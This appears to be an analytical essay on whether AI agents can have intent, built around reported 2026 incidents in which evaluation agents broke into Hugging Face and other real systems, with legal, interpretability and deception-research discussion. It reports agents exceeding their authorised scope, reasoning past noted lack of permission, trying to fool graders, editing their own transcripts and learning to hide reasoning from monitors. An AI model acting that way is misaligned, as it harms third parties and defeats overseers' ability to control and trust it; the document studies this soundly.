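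In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were more interested in how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. They hoped that records on Hugging Face would show them how to fool it. But OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results. The agents still had the intention despite their mistake, just as a man who plants a dud bomb, believing it will work, still intends an explosion.

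Some agents had a different purpose. Wijk and colleagues found that agents helped with the attack partly because they were inclined to help their peers, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. A court asking why "the AI" entered Hugging Face might need different answers for different agents, even though most were copies of one model.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). This is relevant to whether the agents intended damage, but they could have intended to enter without intending damage, as a careful burglar does.

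### Did the models know they had no permission?

An agent can intend to enter a system without knowing that it lacks permission. Lack of permission is rarely anyone's aim. The agents would presumably have accepted an invitation from Hugging Face, so a counterfactual test implies that they did not aim to enter without permission. The test gives the same result for most burglars. When permission matters, the useful question is therefore whether the intruder knew it lacked permission.

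Intent depends on the agent's beliefs, so a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may intend to enter a computer but not to enter a real one without permission. That would be a good reason not to attribute the second intent to a model that had accepted what Anthropic told it. OpenAI's agents had less room for such a mistake. One of them wrote that they were attacking a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then gave the goal as a reason to continue. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

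Another agent paused after writing that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. A different agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. It may have sincerely believed it had permission, although the other agent had no power to give it.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and they warn that it often adopted the agents' point of view. This is a serious limitation, but a bias in the agents' favour would more likely hide their awareness of wrongdoing than exaggerate it.

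Anthropic's models differed from one another. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the original record, adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often. This suggests that it had intended to enter a real system but believed it was allowed to. It almost never checked that belief, which is a reason to call it reckless.

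The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. When it later realised that its target was real, it stopped. This is the strongest case for an honest mistake, although Anthropic thinks the model interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing. Stopping may have been luck, since the model usually continued the attack in Anthropic's re-runs.

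Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest case to interpret. Early on, it wrote that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic said in July that the model had believed this, but withdrew the claim in September because it had relied too much on what the model said it believed.

If belief in a simulation explained the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely. Anthropic edited the record to make the signs of a real system clearer. The model then acknowledged possible real harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One interpretation is that it had been unsure, because a model that knew the truth would have stopped earlier. Another is that it needed an excuse and stopped when it no longer had one. Either way, the evidence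 supports recklessness more clearly than an honest mistake.

The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it tried and failed to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet investigated this incident in the same depth. Because the model tried to stop, it is risky to assume that it had the same purpose as the others.

These differences matter for prevention even if nobody wants to blame a model. In July, Anthropic suggested that a prompt explaining which systems were in scope would probably have prevented its incidents. The later experiments support this for Opus 4.7, which responded to information about permission. They give less reason to expect such a prompt to work for Mythos 5. OpenAI's agents already had instructions that limited their methods, and put enormous effort into trying to get around them.

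### Who "accesses" a computer under US law

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, cites US Justice Department guidance that requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the accused person knew why the access lacked permission.

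On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered who accesses a website when an AI agent visits it. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can find products on Amazon's site at a user's request. A lower court had blocked the assistant from doing so. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision, according to PYMNTS's *A Court Just Decided Your AI Browser Isn't a Hacker* (2026), which draws on an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

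The court held that "whoever" means a person, so the assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon's computers. The court treated the user, rather than Perplexity, as the one accessing them because the user's own browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers did not. The judges added that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and the result might have been different if Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon directly.

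In the break-ins, no user was sitting at a browser. The agents ran on computers controlled by the AI companies or their contractors, so one of those companies might be the person who accessed the victims' systems. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) points out that identifying that person is the difficult part. To convict the company, prosecutors would also have to prove that it accessed the systems intentionally.

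Techdirt also mentions Robert Morris, whose self-copying program disabled parts of the early internet in 1988. He was convicted under the CFAA even though the harm was accidental. But Morris had designed his program to enter other people's computers, and the appeals court held that prosecutors did not have to prove he also intended the damage. By contrast, nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have wanted the models to enter the victims' systems.

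Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, accepts that an AI agent might act intentionally but thinks that intent would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies" (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). If he is right, investigators could prove that an agent intended to break in and still fail to make a case against its developer.

### If the agent had been an employee

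Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the attack would make them read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

Much depends on how the law treats the agent, as a comparison with an employee shows. An employee who did these things could be guilty of hacking, and the company might then be guilty too. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that, under the rule US courts have applied to companies since 1909, the company can be guilty only if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company.

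If courts extended this rule to AI agents, the system's intent could help convict its developer. The courts would have to decide whether the agents were acting within their job and meant to benefit OpenAI. The agents were trying to pass OpenAI's test, but by cheating, which would have made its results useless to the company. That would not necessarily defeat the claim, because a human employee can also harm an employer while trying to impress it. The larger obstacle is that the rule requires a crime by an employee. If only a person can violate the CFAA, an agent's conduct is not a crime for which the company could be liable.

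### When a company has been warned

A company that did not intend the first break-in may find it harder to say the same about later ones. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to have such an incident can say that it did not know its models could behave this way. He thinks that after several incidents, another would be at least "knowing".

Tucker reports that Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI revealed that its models had entered another Australian government agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). So companies now know such break-ins are possible. But under the Model Penal Code, knowledge of a result requires practical certainty, and whether a company has that certainty depends partly on how we describe the risk.

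In July, Anthropic reported break-ins in six of 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 23,500. A break-in is therefore far from a practical certainty in any single run. The chance of at least one in another 100,000 runs would be about 98.6% if the risk stayed the same and the runs were independent. Both assumptions are doubtful, because Anthropic has since made its test environments more secure and four of the six runs with break-ins used the same faulty evaluation.

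The relevant risk is also much higher if a company knows that a test environment is faulty. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour on the real internet. Still, someone who had read them and knowingly left the same connection open could hardly claim that another break-in was unforeseeable.

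Even awareness of a risk might not satisfy the CFAA, because in 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the Act's main rule on unauthorised access to information. Kajunju's argument is therefore stronger for laws that require only recklessness or negligence. Michael Zweiback, a former prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The CFAA does punish people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they accessed the computer intentionally.

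What OpenAI's employees saw before the attack is better evidence than other companies' disclosures. OpenAI says in its technical report that one internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call team advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over the server that supplied their software packages. Staff blocked the routes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

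OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its response did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. A prosecutor could try to combine what different employees knew, as in the case of the toy company and its lead paint. But this would show at most that the company knew its agents might escape again. None of these employees appears to have known that the agents would attack Hugging Face, let alone wanted them to.

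Earlier cases suggest that proving recklessness would also be difficult. Just Security describes the prosecution of Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents in which they had threatened people or other dogs or been out of control. She had ignored repeated warnings, and a jury convicted her of second-degree murder. But a jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a fatal fire in a Pinto, although prosecutors argued that its executives knew about the design flaw. OpenAI had fewer warnings than Knoller and took some precautions, but a company that kept testing in the same way after the attack would have a weaker defence.

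### The lawsuit and calls for new laws

Kovacs (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, that OpenAI is facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. In civil cases, a negligence claim does not depend on intent, but a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access, as a prosecution under the Act does.

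Lawmakers are also debating whether to change federal law. Some of the people Johnson interviewed favour new laws, while others would use existing rules on unfair or deceptive business practices. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, doubts that amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to apply equally to all technologies. Congress could follow that principle by extending the CFAA to reckless access, but the change would also apply to people, including a security researcher who carelessly tests the wrong company's website.

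### Using a system to commit a crime

The law can already connect a person with an act that someone else carried out. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, the law treats a person who uses someone innocent to commit a crime as having committed it personally. If a man tells a nurse that a syringe of poison contains medicine and she kills a patient by injecting it, he is the murderer. US federal law has a similar rule for anyone who wilfully causes another person to do something that would be a crime if they did it themselves.

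Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to get a rival's customer list, knowing that the agent will have to break in. The manager intends the break-in and is using the agent to carry it out. It should make no difference whether the agent also intends it. If an adult sends a five-year-old to steal a purse, the child may intend to take it, but the law treats her as an innocent agent because she is too young to commit a crime. An AI agent could be innocent in the same sense, since it is not a legal person.

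Innocent agency does not help prosecutors with the 2026 incidents, because it requires the person behind the act to have the necessary state of mind. OpenAI wanted its agents to attack only the programs in the test.

Secondary liability covers people who help or encourage someone else's crime, so it requires an underlying crime. If an AI agent cannot commit one, nobody can be guilty of helping it. Proof that the agent acted intentionally would not change that. But if a human hacker uses a company's model to commit a crime, the company might have assisted that crime.

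Even then, Just Security explains, prosecutors generally have to show that the company meant to help the crime succeed. It compares Backpage, whose staff edited prostitution ads to help advertisers avoid detection, with FedEx, which allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after officials had warned it. Several people who ran Backpage were convicted or pleaded guilty, but prosecutors dropped the case against FedEx during trial. A developer looks more like FedEx if it offers hackers the same service as everyone else, and more like Backpage if it helps them avoid its own safeguards.

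Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, US courts generally treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very likely and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning during the evaluations, and it later found that its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the attack. Switching off monitoring to avoid learning about break-ins could amount to wilful blindness by executives, but simply failing to extend it to these tests would not. Wilful blindness is a substitute for knowledge, so it cannot supply a purpose that nobody had.

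### When the system's intent is evidence about people

A finding about a system's intent can still help investigators choose which human decisions to examine. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that training had reinforced them. If the agents attacked Hugging Face in order to cheat, investigators should ask who had noticed signs of this cheating and what they did about it. If the agents had instead attacked because they misunderstood which systems they were allowed to use, the wording of the instructions would matter more.

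Explaining a model's mistake can also reveal a mistake by someone else. Anthropic gave its internal research model false information at the start because it had misunderstood how its evaluation partner had set up the tests. The more we think this information explains the break-in, the more important it is to ask why nobody checked the connection. If Mythos 5 would have stopped only if the evidence was unambiguous, correcting the prompt might not have been enough, and investigators should also examine how Anthropic trained and tested the model.

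A system's purpose is indirect evidence of what a person intended, because a system can acquire a purpose that its developers tried to prevent. The evidence would be most useful if the purpose matched something in the company's instructions or internal messages. Suppose an agent repeatedly breaks into competitors' systems but ignores easier targets with equally useful data. That pattern would justify looking for an employee who had asked for information about competitors, but prosecutors would still need evidence of the request.

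For other questions, the system's intent changes nothing. If a manager orders a break-in, the manager's intention is enough. If a statute bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously, proving that the AI had its own purpose will not help. And if a victim claims that Anthropic was negligent in leaving a test connected to the internet, the connection was open whether or not Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation.

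## What behaviour, stated reasoning and internals can show

Ashton points out that investigators can open an algorithm and rerun it, whereas jurors cannot look inside a defendant's head, as the judge in *Moloney* reminded them. But investigators can do this only if they have access to the system. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they could not query the research model mainly involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Wijk and colleagues relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) found no sign in their report or OpenAI's that anyone had examined the model's internal workings. The investigators therefore had to rely on what the agents did and wrote, which is much the same kind of evidence a jury has.

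### Behaviour when the goal is unknown

A deception detector is a method for recognising when an AI system is trying to mislead someone. To test one, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples, because labelling them requires knowing what a model believes and wants.

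The argument starts from the intentional stance. If we know two of the three things an agent believes, wants and does, we can often infer the third. With animals, we can usually guess the goal, such as food, safety or a mate. If a hungry dog takes food from the table only when its owner is out of the room, it presumably believes that the owner would stop it. With a language model, we see only the behaviour, and many combinations of goals and beliefs fit it. Saying that the model wants to reduce its error score in training helps no more than saying that a dog wants to spread its genes.

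A model's beliefs are also less stable than an animal's, since a few words in the prompt can change them. And a chatbot's only actions are its statements. If a man says the ice on a lake is safe but walks around it, his route shows what he really believes. A chatbot can contradict itself, but neither statement is better evidence of what it really believes. Agents that run code or send emails give investigators more evidence, because they can act on a belief they have denied holding.

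Misleading behaviour does not always involve an intention to mislead. A stick insect fools predators with the shape of its body. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden, because it has learned that whining opens the door. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting from a learned habit rather than trying to change the owner's mind.

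They find that several published examples of AI deception have simpler explanations:

| Example | What the model did | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loan summaries | Described applicants of some nationalities more critically, which got around a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality | Training produced a habit of criticising those applicants |
| Bioweapon question | Gave a wrong answer after the user said that the right one would help build a weapon | It wanted to refuse but had instructions to reply with a single letter |
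| MASK, a test of honesty | Played a guard who assures the US president that secret documents are safe | It was writing fiction |
| Insider trading | Played a trading program that uses a confidential tip and then hides this from its manager | It was playing the part it had been given |
| "You are Qwen" | Google's Gemini claimed to be Qwen, a different AI model | The prompt changed what it believed about itself |

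In the bioweapon case, the model often followed its wrong answer with a note that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. Someone trying to fool the user would not add such a note.

Smith and colleagues also tested how seriously models take the MASK scenarios. They asked several Google models whether a model in real use would be likely to receive such instructions, and used instructions from real developers as a control. All but one of the models rated most groups of MASK instructions much less plausible than the real ones. The question itself may have led the models to doubt the instructions. But the guard's reply to the president already contained stage directions such as "I snap to attention", which suggests the model had treated the scene as fiction from the start.

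In a follow-up, they told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself. After a MASK scenario, it almost always dropped the character. After the prompt that called it Qwen, they found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen, although a prompt to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect. So two false statements can look alike even though one is part of a performance and the other is a sincere mistake.

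### The comparison with ape language

Researchers can also be too quick to see intentions in a model. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), compares research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that people did not want) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Many scientists concluded that apes could learn language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped so too, but when he recorded and statistically analysed everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, he found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim. Nim may also have learned only that making lots of signs brought food sooner. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

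Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the research on scheming, including its reliance on anecdotes. In a well-known story, GPT-4 pretended to be a blind person so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Another weakness is a lack of proper controls. In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This shows that the model could hide what it knew, but also that it followed instructions. In another, models played chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 often cheated, but they object that the researchers also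 counted unexpected moves as cheating. The researchers reasoned that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it might just have played badly.

Summerfield and colleagues also suspect that alarming stories make ordinary behaviour look sinister. If researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down, it sometimes carries on with the task. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better might waver in the same way, and nobody would find that frightening. They compare a model in such a story to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance does not show how the actor behaves off stage.

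These are good objections to particular experiments, but Summerfield and colleagues say the objections do not show that scheming is impossible. Researchers can also study models in ways that Terrace could not study Nim, such as by running the same situation thousands of times and publishing every transcript. This helps them test whether a model is behaving like an actor playing a part. If it hides its failures when it plays a tutor, a programmer and a banker, and also when it has no part to play, the parts do not explain the behaviour.

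The evidence has also changed since 2025, because nobody wrote the 2026 break-ins as stories to tempt a model into misconduct. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's agents even submitted a false tip to a real police department. So it is no longer plausible that such behaviour occurs only in fictional scenarios. The reasons for it are still uncertain, since a model could send a false tip by mistake or because it thinks the police department is simulated.

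### What a model writes before it answers

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The paper warns that monitoring misses some misbehaviour, and that developers could make it less useful by changing how they build models.

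To find out how complete models' written reasoning is, researchers gave them multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint, such as the answer hidden in the data that accompanied the question. The hint often made a model switch to the suggested answer. The researchers then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Summerfield and colleagues report in one passage that the reasoning mentioned it in only 20% to 30% of cases, but in another that the reasoning left it out in 20% to 30% of cases. Under either report, in at least a fifth of cases models left out something that had influenced their answer.

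Some researchers interpret these omissions as attempts to deceive. Summerfield and colleagues reply that nobody has established how often a model would leave out a hint without intending to deceive. Their objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that the written reasoning can leave out part of what caused an answer.

Written reasoning is more reliable for showing that a model intended to deceive than for ruling it out. Smith and colleagues think that a transcript is usually easy to label if the model clearly states that it intends to deceive someone. But if researchers treated every other transcript as honest, they would miss any deception that the model did not write down, and could not test whether their detectors caught it.

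In 2025, this problem was less serious because models usually had to write down a complicated plan to carry it out, but that is changing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Smith and colleagues warn that future models might write in code or reason without words.

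A model may also learn what monitors look for. Summerfield and colleagues describe evidence that models can learn to leave their intentions out of their stated reasoning when developers monitor it for cheating. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, training a model on texts that describe such monitors can lead it to evade them.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they researched how to alter or delete them, as Henry notes. Wijk and colleagues found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they checked for this. All were minor, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed better ones. The possibility of tampering weakens a transcript as evidence of innocence more than as evidence of guilt, since an agent that edits its own transcript has little reason to add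 incriminating material.

### Looking for plans inside a model

When a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which hold the information it is using. In their Sokoban experiments, Bush and colleagues found a plan in a small game-playing system and changed the system's behaviour by altering that plan. Researchers at Anthropic have since done something similar with a large language model.

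Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built their tool from two copies of the model they wanted to study. They trained the first copy to describe an activation in ordinary English, and the second to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Both improve together, because the second can do well only if the first has put the right information into words. The researchers measure success as

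1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average activation every time. The tools scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions missed 20% to 40% of the variation.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, the tool's description of the model's activations repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The model then ended the second line with "rabbit".

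A description could match the outcome by luck, so the researchers tested whether the plan affected what the model wrote. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description, then used the second copy to turn the original and edited descriptions back into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's activation at the end of the first line. With a strong enough change, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

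This is good evidence that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance and that the choice affected what it wrote. Like the Sokoban plans, this choice is the kind of fact that Ashton's definitions require. Finding an intention to deceive would be harder, because researchers would have to find a representation of what another person will believe and show that the model chose its words to produce that belief.

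The tool can also reveal suspicions that a model does not mention, such as that it is being tested. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports signs of this suspicion in Claude on 26% of the problems in a standard programming test, but in under 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the signs became less common when they made a test more realistic, as we would expect if the tool were detecting real suspicion.

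But the descriptions sometimes contain invented details. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, for example, the tool may name a king who does not appear in it. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. An investigator should therefore treat a description such as "the user must not find out" as a lead, and check it by changing the activation or the prompt.

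Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a different technique to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. They conclude that models have a small set of internal representations that they can report and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. If they are right, this division may help investigators distinguish an aim that a model uses in its reasoning from a habit that produces the same behaviour. They take no position on whether models have conscious experiences.

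On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that a complete account of how a model works has proved difficult to achieve, but that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving practical. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that do this, though the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similarly moved away from seeking complete explanations a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains.

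There may also be intentions that no such tool could find in one place. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often uses discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can predict this and prepare for it, but the program may have no internal representation of a discovered attack, because each one emerges from its search for good moves. As with Sartor's two draughts programs, whether the program intends these attacks depends on whether intentions must be internal states.

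### One false statement, four explanations

In the insider-trading scenario, the model plays a trading program called Alpha. Suppose it receives a confidential tip, buys the shares and later tells its manager that it used only public information. This false statement has at least four possible explanations. The model may have lost track of the tip, which would be an error. It may be imitating the many traders in its training data who deny using such tips. It may be playing a dishonest trader for a user it does not expect to fool. Or it may be trying to make the manager believe something false.

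In the original experiment, the model sometimes wrote "I can't admit to acting on insider information" before it answered. This makes it very unlikely that the answer was a mistake, but a model playing a dishonest trader might write the same thing, so the written reasoning does not settle whether the model intended to deceive.

Researchers could rerun the scenario in three separate versions. In the first, a reviewer with no connection to the manager asks the model to list all the information it had when it made the trade. In the second, before asking about the trade, the manager mentions having already read the tip. In the third, the same choice comes up in realistic work, where the model has no character to play and the manager has not seen the tip.

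| Explanation | Reviewer asks what it knew | Manager has already read the tip | Realistic work, no character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Leaves out the tip | Corrects itself | May make the same mistake |
| Imitation | Lists the tip | Still denies using it | Probably denies using it |
| Role-play | Lists the tip | Admits using it | Tells the truth |
| Intent to deceive | Lists the tip if the manager won't find out | Admits using it | Denies using it |

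The reviewer's question identifies an error. The second change identifies imitation by removing what the model could gain by lying, similar to the behavioural test proposed by Ward and colleagues. Role-play and deceit look the same under both changes, since a good actor would have a dishonest trader confess once the manager knew, so the third change is needed to tell them apart.

It is also the hardest to carry out, because the model has to find the situation believable. Tools that translate activations could help. If they showed that the model regarded the manager as fictional, engineers could try to weaken that belief and see whether the denials stopped. If the model still denied using the tip, role-play would be a less likely explanation.

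Each version also needs many runs and a control. Suppose the model denies using the tip in 70 of 100 runs when the manager has not read it and in 68 of 100 when the manager has. That two-point difference could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 6.5 percentage points. A fall from 70 to 15 would be strong evidence that the manager's knowledge matters. As a control, the manager could mention having read an unrelated email. If denials fell as much, the model might only be reacting to a manager who seems to be checking up on it.

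### Checks before release

A developer can ask these questions before a model has harmed anyone, to predict what the model will do and decide what to fix. For these purposes, the developer can act on weaker evidence than a criminal court would need.

Developers usually begin with behaviour. Anthropic has published Petri, which automatically tests how a model behaves in many scenarios, and Bloom, which generates tests for whatever trait the developer chooses. An update to Petri added 70 scenarios and made the tests more realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Developers can also replay real conversations through a new model. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that this measures misbehaviour more accurately.

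A clean test result does not rule out rare lying. If a model never lies about its work in 10,000 independent test runs, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000, but that could still mean up to about 300 lies in a million conversations. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use, which is doubtful if it often suspects that it is being tested.

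Internal evidence is similarly one-sided. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper on deception detectors, as saying that interpretability may be able to show that a model has harmful aims, but that "failure to do so tells us little". A developer who finds no plan to deceive should therefore still limit what the model can access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

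Developers can also test their checks on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic has trained models to sabotage the company and tested whether its audits could catch them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI auditors a model trained to have harmful aims, and the auditors found the cause more often when they could use the tool that translates activations. But Smith and colleagues caution that such training may produce only a habit, so an audit that catches a model trained to sabotage might still miss one that works out for itself how to deceive.

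It may be easier to look for statements the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues point out that this would cover deliberate lies without anyone having to prove an intention to mislead. The developer would still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts. This approach would also miss a model that misleads people by leaving things out.

When a check finds something, the remedy depends on the explanation. Pre-release versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, a model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and still did so when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had become convinced that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions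 into English but not the answers. Correcting such data addresses a mistaken belief about the user. If the model had instead switched languages to evade an English-language monitor, the developer would have had to look for whatever had taught it to avoid monitoring.

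## Whether talk of machine intent moves blame away from people

Suppose a company's tests show that its recommender upsets users to keep them watching. An executive could tell reporters that the system chose this method itself and that nobody at the company wanted it. Both statements might be true, but together they sound like an excuse. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a long-standing worry among social scientists that blaming technology protects the engineers, executives and institutions whose decisions shaped it.

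The opposite worry is that denying machine intent makes harm look like an accident. If the company insisted that software cannot mean to do anything, it could call the distress a glitch. Engineers might then remove the worst videos without asking why the recommender picked them.

A company can defend itself by minimizing its software's role. Killoran and Park describe a lawsuit in which patients' families allege that UnitedHealth used an algorithm it knew was wrong 90% of the time to deny care that physicians had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

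In principle, a machine's intent and a company's responsibility can coexist. Whether people keep them apart in practice is a question for experiments.

### Knowledge, lies and blame

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave each of 513 people in the US one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or does not. In some versions many people fall ill, and in others heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody falls ill.

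Participants attributed about as much knowledge and desire to the robot as to the human and the company. On average, they did not think any version of Jarvis wanted to pollute the water. They also did not prefer to say that the robot merely "had information" about the pollution, though they had that option.

These answers are weak evidence that robots really know things. Freire and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which people saw pursuit and conflict in a film of moving triangles and circles. The story also stated whether Jarvis knew, so participants only had to accept that description.

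Blame depended much more on the agent's knowledge than on the type of agent. Knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, and the type of agent for about 4%. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They even blamed the knowing robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, although this difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

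Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, attributing knowledge to a machine does not stop that search. The experiment cannot confirm this, because participants did not rate the farming company that used the robot.

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, asked 333 participants directly about intention. They read about a hotel receptionist, either human or robot, who thinks the manager is in her office but tells a guest that she is out. In half the versions, the manager has just left, so the statement is accidentally true. The intention figures below are derived from Kneer's regression results.

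| Share of participants who said that the receptionist | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Lied (statement false) | 92% | 92% |
| Lied (statement accidentally true) | 75% | 64% |
| Intended to deceive (statement false) | 83% | 85% |
| Intended to deceive (statement accidentally true) | 97% | 78% |

Participants blamed the robot and the human about equally in both cases. When the statement was accidentally true, they were less likely to say the robot intended to deceive, but did not blame it measurably less.

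People do not attribute intentions to machines in every setting. Kneer mentions another study in which people accepted an AI system's painting as art but would not say that the system had wanted to make a painting or had made one intentionally.

### Harmful side effects

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that moral judgments can affect judgments of intention. He described a company chairman who approves a plan to raise profits and says he does not care what it does to the environment. In one version the plan harms the environment, and in the other it helps.

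*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a project that recreates classic psychology experiments with AI agents as participants, gives the original results. Knobe questioned 78 people in a Manhattan park. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman had caused it intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the help said that he had helped intentionally. Knobe then asked 42 people about a lieutenant whose order moves soldiers into danger or out of it. In that case, 77% said that he had intentionally caused the harm, and 30% said that he had intentionally helped.

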